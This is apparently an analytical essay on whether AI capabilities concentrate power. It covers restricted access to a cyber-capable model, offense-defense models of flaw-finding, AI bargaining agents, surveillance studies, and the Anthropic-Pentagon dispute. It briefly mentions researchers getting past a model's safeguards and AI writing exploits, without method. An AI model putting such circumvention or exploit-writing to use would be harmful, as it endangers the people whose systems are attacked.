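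On 26 June, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A source cited in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) said there were more than 100, including many of the country's largest companies. The government didn't explain how it chose them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

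The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It described this partly as a continuation of existing work. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 at first returned only to the approved American organisations.

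In August, Anthropic began letting customers with its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but they couldn't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a person who receives only a patch can't steer the model towards an attack.

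ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still couldn't use, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported. Pilz and colleagues' two effects concern the cost of training, but here permission had similar effects. ENISA reached the level that others had reached in June, but again couldn't use the best model.

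### Who has access now

Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | 75 |
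| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Specialized Access, the most restricted level, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this level. Anthropic allows fewer people to do the more dangerous work, as one would expect if danger influences access.

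The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, again with safeguards. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can therefore apply to use a better model for defensive work than the one Anthropic gave to 50 organisations in April, at less than a third of the price.

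This is a large increase in access over eight months, but the users still depend on one supplier. Neither the volunteer nor JPMorganChase holds a copy of the model, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees a breach of its policies. The June order showed that the US government can make Anthropic do this for everyone.

### What one case can show

The Anthropic case shows that danger can lead a company to restrict one skill of a model while selling the rest. It also counts heavily against the claim that a capability determines access, because people's decisions changed much more than the technology did. Between April and July, models of roughly similar ability at finding flaws were available first to 50 organisations, then to 200, then only to some of those with the older version, and then also to 100 or more that the US government had approved.

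We can't judge from one case how often dangerous capabilities end up in few hands, and this one attracted attention because of the restrictions. Fuzzers, the earlier tools for finding flaws, were free for anyone to download. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But both cases involve the same government at about the same time, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be.

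The result also depended on who built the model first. Anthropic wanted to restrict it and had not released the weights. If a company that publishes its weights had built it first, the Commerce Department's letter would have had little effect on people who had already downloaded them.

The effect on power is even harder to determine, because nobody measured how power was distributed before and after. Every repaired flaw takes an opportunity away from criminals and foreign spies, and perhaps from American spies too. But the US government also showed that it could cut off its allies from a technology they wanted. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues that people shouldn't interpret the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also led to a shutdown for American customers. Still, the ability to cut off allies is a form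 of power, and the government learned that it has this ability even if it didn't particularly mean to use it.

### How long exclusive access lasts

Restrictions on a model matter less once other developers have built something as good and made it widely available. The diffusion lag is the time this takes. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. This roughly matches Semafor's estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the frontier. But Anthropic was forecasting when its rivals would have such models, and the public would wait longer if those rivals restricted them too.

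Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm from a dangerous capability depends on how long the capability takes to spread from the biggest developers to malicious or irresponsible people. A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also prolongs the period when only the first holders have the capability.

With a lag of a year or less, no one can hold a lasting monopoly on any fixed level of skill. This supports the access view's claim that scarcity is hard to maintain, and it means *q* for a given skill should fall over time.

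But a few months can be a long time for someone who wants to use a capability before others get it. OpenAI's agents found 2,308 possible bugs in Linux in 12 hours, and such a run could be repeated about 360 times in six months. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw. A group planning a coup needs its advantage on only one day. The harm exclusive access can do therefore depends on how long it lasts compared with the time someone needs to act, and for hacking it lasts much longer than that.

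Open models can also fall further behind in capability while their lag in time stays constant. Suppose they stay six months behind, but the leading companies use AI to make their research three times faster. Those six months would then contain as much progress as eighteen months did before, so the gap in capability would be much larger. If Davidson and his co-authors are right that automated AI research will let one project pull ahead, the capability gap might show this before the time lag does.

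Lags measured from a public release also leave out any time the model was used privately before it. Many of Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it. If a company uses a model privately for four months, and open models match it three months after its release, the capability has taken seven months to spread. If the company never releases the model, there is no release date to count from, and the measured lag might stay at three months while the company's real lead grows.

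### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer could go further than Anthropic did with Mythos and keep its best model entirely inside the company. This would prevent customers from misusing the model, but it would create the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. The Forethought report recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting unauthorised access to a model without guardrails.

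Keeping a model internal could also lengthen the lag, because people can't train rival models on answers they never see. Anthropic had already caught people trying to train rival models on its models' answers.

A company worried that its next model will be dangerous could stop training it or delay its release, and these choices have very different effects on access. If the company stops training, nobody gets the capability from that model. If it finishes the model and delays only the release, its executives and the staff they choose have the capability to themselves for longer, and they can use it to build the next model.

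## Does power even out when everyone has the capability?

Suppose everyone can use a capability at the same price. On the access view, power should then be no more concentrated than before the capability existed, and perhaps less. But people with the same capability still differ in money, staff, computing power and legal authority, so the outcome depends on how much those differences matter once everyone has the capability.

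### How much an advantage counts

Economists study such questions with a *contest success function*, which turns the resources that two rivals commit into each one's chance of winning. In a common version, if A commits resources *a* and B commits *b*, A's chance is:

*a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly extra resources affect the outcome. In a raffle between two people, *m* is 1, because someone with twice as many tickets as her rival is twice as likely to win. In an auction, *m* is in effect infinite, because the higher bidder always wins. If A has twice B's resources, A's chances are:

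| Decisiveness (*m*) | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

A and B have the same tools in every row, so unequal access can't explain why A wins 59% of the time in one row and 94% in another.

A new tool that makes both sides ten times as effective doesn't change the odds in this formula, because the tens cancel out. A shared tool shifts the balance only if it helps one side more than the other or changes *m*. Suppose A has twice B's resources and *m* is 0.5. An AI system then makes its users five times as effective and raises *m* to 1, perhaps because contests that used to depend on luck now depend on how many copies of the system each side can run. If only A has the system, A's advantage is 10 to 1 and A wins 91% of the time. If both have it, the advantage is 2 to 1 again and most of A's gain disappears, but the higher *m* means A still wins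 67% of the time, compared with 59% before the system existed.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can also represent each side's share of a prize. If both sides put their whole share into the next round, an advantage of *r* to 1 becomes *r*ᵐ to 1. After three rounds, a 2 to 1 advantage grows to 256 to 1 if *m* is 2, but shrinks to 1.09 to 1 if *m* is 0.5.

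Hirshleifer also discusses contests in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. In the simplest version, A wins 73% of the time with 2 units against B's 1. A tool that doubles both sides' resources widens the gap to 2 units and raises A's chance to 88%. In such a contest, a tool that everyone shares equally can concentrate power even though the contest's decisiveness hasn't changed.

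There don't seem to be good measurements of which formula fits contests that involve AI, or of what *m* would be. The value of *m* also depends on the rules of the contest, not just on the technology. Software that wins a party a few more votes in every district gains it a few more seats under proportional representation, but could gain it nearly all the seats if the largest party in each district takes the seat. Neither what the software can do nor the voting system is a matter of access, so a rule about access alone would not address either.

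### Why the poorer side may fight harder

The calculations so far take each side's commitment as given. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer lets the two sides choose. Each divides its resources *R* between productive effort *E* and fighting effort *F*, which Heley (2022), who implemented the model in code, writes as:

*E*₁ + *F*₁ = *R*₁ and *E*₂ + *F*₂ = *R*₂

In Hirshleifer's model, two sides produce a joint income and fight over how to divide it. He found that the poorer side has reason to put relatively more effort into fighting, so it often improves its position relative to the richer side. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when the contest is decisive enough.

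Suppose A has 2 units of resources, B has 1, *m* is 1, and joint income is the sum of the two productive efforts. Each side does best by putting 0.75 units into fighting, which is three-quarters of B's resources but only three-eighths of A's, and they split the income equally. If *m* is 2, B puts everything into fighting and still gets half. If *m* is 4, A gets about 65% of the income, slightly less than its two-thirds share of the resources. A improves its relative position only if *m* is above about 4.3. Fighting also reduces the joint income. With *m* at 2, it uses up two of the three units that could have gone into production.

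*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

This supports the access view, because B can fight back only with weapons that work. It is less reassuring for a journalist facing a security service, who can't spend three-quarters of her time defending her phone. The richer side in Hirshleifer's model also holds back because fighting costs it income, but a government that can run AI hackers cheaply has less reason to.

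### Attack and defence as both sides improve

When attackers and defenders get the same improvement, it can help the attackers at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a simple model of software flaws. A system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of usable flaws is:

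*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*, since nobody can find more flaws than there are. Here are the results for a program with 100 flaws, when a security service searches for ways in and the program's maintainers search for things to repair:

| Flaws the maintainers find | Usable flaws if the service makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the service makes twice the effort |
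|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |

When the maintainers and the service each find only a few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so a better tool gives the service more ways to break in. But once the maintainers have found most of the flaws, the service has few left to use.

The richer side's advantage also shrinks between the first and last rows of the table. Twice the effort gets the service twice as many usable flaws in the first row, but only one more in the last, even though it has now found every flaw in the program. When the weaker side can do nearly the whole job, the stronger side's extra resources are almost worthless. This is the best case for the idea that wide access evens out power, but it requires the tool to be very good as well as widely available.

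Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its forces wherever the defensive line is thin, so a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one. They argue that missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern.

Real programmers also keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think better tools would clearly favour defenders only if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, which would help by leaving attackers fewer flaws that defenders had missed. In 2019, human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed. AI has improved enormously since then, as OpenAI's Linux run showed, but nobody knows how many flaws Linux has left, so it could be near the first row of the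 table or the last.

Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers, the defender is sometimes the more powerful party. A dictator also has computer systems to protect, and dissidents would find it harder to expose a surveillance network that had no security flaws left.

### Who gains most from the same tool?

Experiments on AI at work test whether equal access narrows the gap between strong and weak users. One of the largest, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave workers an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant was built on GPT-3 and suggested replies that workers could use or ignore.

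Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. During occasional outages, people who had used the assistant for several months still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned something.

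The assistant made the workers more equal to one another, but not necessarily to their employer. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. A company that can train people this quickly depends less on its experienced staff, who may have less leverage when they ask for a raise. The researchers did not have the data on wages or labour demand needed to settle this.

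*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and his co-authors, reports a trial in Kenya that had the opposite result. The researchers gave some small-business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4 and found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those doing well may have done more than 15% better.

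The trial followed 640 owners for about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Half could consult the adviser over WhatsApp, and the other half got ordinary training guides. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, which could cost money without solving the underlying problem.

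GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with a newer model. The result shows that weaker users *can* lose from equal access, but not that they would today. A newer experiment suggests that different traits may now determine who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. AI helped on average, but grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained most. People who were good at getting useful answers out of the AI and checking them gained most, while those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Giving people diagrams of the main concepts made their results less unequal.

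These differences could matter a lot in a contest, even when both sides have the same AI. Suppose A is twice as effective as B and *m* is 2, so A wins 80% of the time. If AI makes B 36% more effective and doesn't help A, as with the support workers, A's chance falls to 68%. If AI makes A 15% more effective and B 10% less, as it may have done in Kenya, A's chance rises to 87%.

### When AI agents bargain

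A support worker who improves doesn't make a colleague's work worse. Bargaining over a price is more like a contest, because each dollar the buyer saves costs the seller a dollar.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, each employee's agent had an even chance of being Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

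The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If this happened in ordinary markets, people with weaker agents might not know they were getting worse deals.

Earlier experiments with older models had similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. Against a buyer with a strong model, sellers with weak models received 9.5% less on average than sellers with a strong one. Buyers with weak models paid about 2% more. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term *agentic inequality* for disparities that come from unequal access to AI agents or from agents of unequal ability.

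These results are compatible with the access view, since everyone had an agent but only some people had a good one. Experiments that give both sides the same model are more revealing. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If a large retailer and its thousands of small suppliers all used Alibaba's models, equal access would favour the retailer.

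Among one company's models, the stronger one usually took the larger share, but this didn't hold reliably between companies. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' best models. The models differed more consistently in how often they made serious mistakes. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best.

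That suggests a decent minimum standard could prevent many of the worst losses even if some people still had better agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a baseline service, or to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely, but also that agents could help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users.

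Equally good agents may still produce unequal results, because people have to instruct them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used car. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked. They report that the results were, if anything, more unequal than when people bargained for themselves. But Anthropic found that telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference. The studies may disagree partly because Anthropic's participants gave their instructions in an interview of under ten minutes, while Imas, Lee and Misra asked theirs for a whole strategy.

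All of this bears on power only indirectly. Someone who gets $38 for a bicycle has made a bad deal, but her agent could have refused it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that in a large competition between AI agents, long conversations were associated with dominant behaviour and were more likely to end without a deal. The chance to walk away limits what a dominant agent can take, but a journalist has no such protection against a government that is hacking her phone.

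Small gains could still add up to power if one company bargained with millions of people and then spent the proceeds on competing for customers or pushing for a change in the law. But none of these experiments tested whether that happens.

Estimating *m* would require varying the resources each side puts into the contest while keeping the AI the same. Zhu and colleagues varied the buyer's budget and found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, because their agents tended to settle for any price within the budget. But the budget was only a spending limit. It didn't give the agent more computing power or bargaining time, so we can't estimate *m* from the result.

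Liang and Xu come closer because they varied how patient each side was. Of the variation in the split that could be explained by their design, patience accounted for 90%. They point out that a company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is. Still, a supplier that will run out of cash on Friday can't wait until Monday, however patient its agent seems.

### When skill is cheap, money matters more

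A gifted hacker with no money can sometimes beat a rich organisation because talent is hard to buy. If everyone can rent the same expert AI, she loses that advantage, and the outcome depends more on who can afford to run the AI for longer. Wide access to a skill could therefore make capital (money and what it buys, such as computers, factories and robots) the scarce input.

OpenAI spent $1,280 on each working attack in its Linux run. At that price, and with access to the same model, an organisation with $10 million could buy about 7,800 attacks, while one with $10,000 could buy seven.

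Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models may not be enough to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need capital to use open models or profit from them. They worry especially that AI makes it easier to extract value from what journalists and researchers publish, and that the actors with the most capital can do this on the largest scale. In the extreme, this could lead to what they call a "capital singularity", in which very few actors control most money, information and markets. They want the people who produce information to bargain collectively with AI companies over its use. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much capital matters.

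Evidence about new businesses is mixed. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimates that, in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about 410,000 more new firms than they otherwise would have. More small firms entered and fewer large ones did. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has helped more people start businesses alone, but the most successful new firms still mostly have teams behind them. A team isn't the same as capital, but the result shows that easier entry doesn't necessarily change which kinds of firms are most successful.

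Capital matters less when there is a limit to what it can usefully buy. A volunteer who maintains a small program may need only a few thousand dollars' worth of AI to find nearly all its flaws, and once those are fixed, even a billionaire would find little left to exploit. Advertising and AI research have no such obvious limit, so a richer rival can keep gaining an advantage by spending more.

A defender of the access view could fairly reply that access includes cost, so someone who can afford seven attacks doesn't really have the same access as someone who can afford 7,800. But "wide access" would then have to mean that everyone can run a similar amount of AI, not just use the same model on the same terms. A developer can't achieve that by releasing a model to the public, because a government would still have more money to spend on running it.

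### Why wide access can lead to central policing

Even if wide access equalised power, the state might react in a way that concentrated it again. Winner feared this would happen with plutonium. In 2019, Bostrom made a more general argument, the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He suggested that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing their misuse.

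He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but with enough people, someone would. If one person in a million would do it in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be 0.1% if a thousand people had the bomb, and there would be about a thousand attacks if a billion people had it.

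Punishing the attackers afterwards wouldn't save the cities. Bostrom concluded that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing, and that some dangers would also require strong global governance. As an illustration of the policing, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI helping the authorities watch for signs of an attack. He didn't propose adopting this now, and he recognised that a government could abuse it.

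In this scenario, wide access concentrates power because people fear one another. They might willingly give the state powers they would never accept from a dictator.

But the argument applies only to capabilities that let one person or a small group do enormous harm, and only if other defences fail. Machine translation doesn't meet the first condition. Flaw-finding might not meet the second, if maintainers can reach the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. Engineered pathogens are more worrying, because one release could spread around the world and vaccines take time to make and distribute.

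Governments may also take control on much weaker grounds than Bostrom had in mind. The US order against Fable 5 was an example, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same tasks. New powers can outlast the danger that justified them. A surveillance system that can find people making pathogens can also find strike organisers, and the government would still have it after better vaccines made the pathogens much less dangerous.

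## Do deployment and oversight change the effect of a capability?

A government that can find strike organisers still has to decide to look for them, and a court or a newspaper may be able to stop it. On the third view, a capability's effect on power therefore depends on what it is used for and whether other people can stop that use, as well as on who holds it. Facial recognition is the best test of this view so far, because police forces under very different governments have bought it and their purchases have left records.

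### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police departments buy facial recognition from private firms through public contracts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched these contracts with news reports of local unrest, counting 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. To identify the contracts, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

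When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented protests. Police buy the most where they expect protests, so those places may have more protests than others even if the technology prevents many. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which the police don't control. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether people in a given prefecture would protest too. The researchers could then test whether good protest weather led to fewer protests where the police already had more AI than where they had less.

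A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. The estimate for AI is imprecise. With all controls included, the reduction is 28%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 54%.

Public banks, hospitals, schools and other state bodies outside the security services also bought AI from these companies, and their purchases had no clear effect on protests. The researchers checked this to rule out the possibility that places that readily adopted AI were simply better governed. The result also allows a comparison of deployments, since the same industry sold technology to the same state, and protests fell only where the police were using it. The comparison is rough because a hospital's system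 may differ from a police system in more than how it is used.

We can't learn much about oversight from the study, because no Chinese prefecture has an independent court that could stop its police. We need to compare countries instead.

### The same technology under other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,488 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021 between sellers in 33 countries and buyers in 92. China made 238 of the sales and the United States 211. Allowing for its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while the United States showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, by 7 to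 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of unrest.

The researchers then looked at what happened to elections. They used an index that covers, among other things, whether the opposition can run, whether anyone harasses it and whether the media are biased. The table shows how much the index changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020 for each standard deviation of extra AI imports in years of high unrest:

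| Buyers | Seller | Change in election index | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | China | −0.56 | 46 |
| Mature democracies | China | +0.09 | 45 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | United States | −0.67 | 46 |

The standard deviation of the index across countries is 0.7, so a fall of 0.56 is large. The figure for American exports is much less certain, and the figure for mature democracies ranges from −0.16 to +0.29 depending on the control variables.

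This is the pattern the third view predicts, and Beraja and colleagues write that the same technology may have different effects in different contexts. But they don't claim that the imports caused the decline. A government that has decided to tighten control may buy cameras and rig elections in the same year, and the elections might have been just as unfair without the cameras. The result for mature democracies has a different weakness, because police there could gain a lot of power over protesters without anyone interfering with a vote, and an index of elections wouldn't measure that.

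They also counted how many of the less democratic countries later became consolidated democracies. Only one did among the 21 that had imported more AI than the median during unrest, compared with five among the 23 that had imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

The Chinese study gives decent evidence of cause and effect under one kind of government, while the export study compares governments but doesn't show cause. No study seems to have done both, so the claim that checks change how facial recognition affects power is plausible and fits the data, but these studies haven't established it.

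### Checks that exist on paper

A democracy may still have no one who can stop a particular AI system. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the history of six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that help authoritarian rule to differ a lot between regimes, but found them under all kinds of government.

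Many of the safeguards have been described as symbolic. American police who search the licence-plate records of the company Flock Safety have to enter a reason, but investigators found that the entries were often too vague for a meaningful audit. The Israeli army said that analysts reviewed each target its Lavender system suggested in Gaza, but press investigations reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking whether the person was male.

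Two of the systems use facial recognition on city streets and transport. Moscow introduced Sfera so that metro passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and past protesters reported that police arrested them before big holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and their operators also have wide discretion because Britain has no specific law on the technology. But outside researchers were able to examine and criticise how the police used the vans.

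Authorities formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. Tests had shown that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch. Auditors could see how it worked, and city officials used their authority to end it. The United States is also a democracy, but the vague log entries at Flock Safety gave nobody comparable control.

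Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that prevent them for later work, so their study leaves open whether checks make a difference. It is better evidence about deployment. In Xinjiang, the cameras that feed the police database are advanced, but the rules for deciding whom to detain are simple. Much of the harm came from what officials chose to do with the output, and they didn't need a very capable model to do it.

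A case from Henan province shows more clearly that deployment can matter separately from access. During the pandemic, Chinese residents needed a green code on their phones to travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The officials gained no new capability but used a system they already had for a new purpose, and the depositors had no workable way to appeal.

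Anastasopoulos and Lian think autocrats get less from AI than people fear. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate searches a million people for ten real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more threats. They argue that better AI can't remove this tradeoff, and that people who suffer from false alarms grow angry with the government.

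The arithmetic is right, but it applies to finding unknown opponents. As they acknowledge, AI works much better when the police already have someone's picture, which seems to be how Moscow's police found past protesters. The consequences of a mistake also depend on oversight. A court can hold a police force liable for 10,000 wrongful arrests, while a government that answers to no court may not mind them much, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest.

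### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to limit what the US government did with its AI model, Claude. Its contracts for national security work banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term, but it refused.

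The government then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. It ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which tasks the model could be used for and who could rule a task out. Access was not in dispute, because the Pentagon already had the model and Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it. Neither side would have had much reason to fight over two clauses if deployment made no difference to the effect of a capability.

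In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case on behalf of a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious point, because a company that can veto an elected government's lawful decisions has power too, and voters can't remove its executives. But "lawful" is a weak limit when a technology is new, since a use may be legal only because no legislature has considered it yet. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was also narrower than it might sound, because it protected only Americans.

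Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had issued two designations under different laws. Two courts therefore heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set one designation aside. She wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim", and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

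The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the courts took very different attitudes to oversight. The California judge examined the government's reasons and rejected them. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority in Washington held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability would let a supplier act as a check on the military, so on this reasoning being able to refuse the military makes a supplier a security risk.

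On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling stood.

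The Pentagon could have ended the contract in the ordinary way and bought from someone else. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used law. A company can plan for losing one customer. If refusing a term can also mean losing every other federal customer and every defence contractor, the next supplier will probably accept the term.

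### Rules inside the model

A contract clause that limits how a customer uses a model works only if someone notices when the customer breaks it. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain uses, so that the check applies wherever the model is used.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. These agents are systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, and would refuse an illegal order as a soldier should. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because AI can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

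Such a model would have to be very reliable. In the earlier coup example, each of the ten commanders refused 30% of the time, and all ten obeyed only about 3% of the time. Suppose one law-following model does the work of all ten and wrongly obeys an illegal order 5% of the time. Its copies will tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so the plotter gets full obedience about 5% of the time. The model therefore protects the country less well than the ten commanders did, even though it refuses far more reliably than any one of them.

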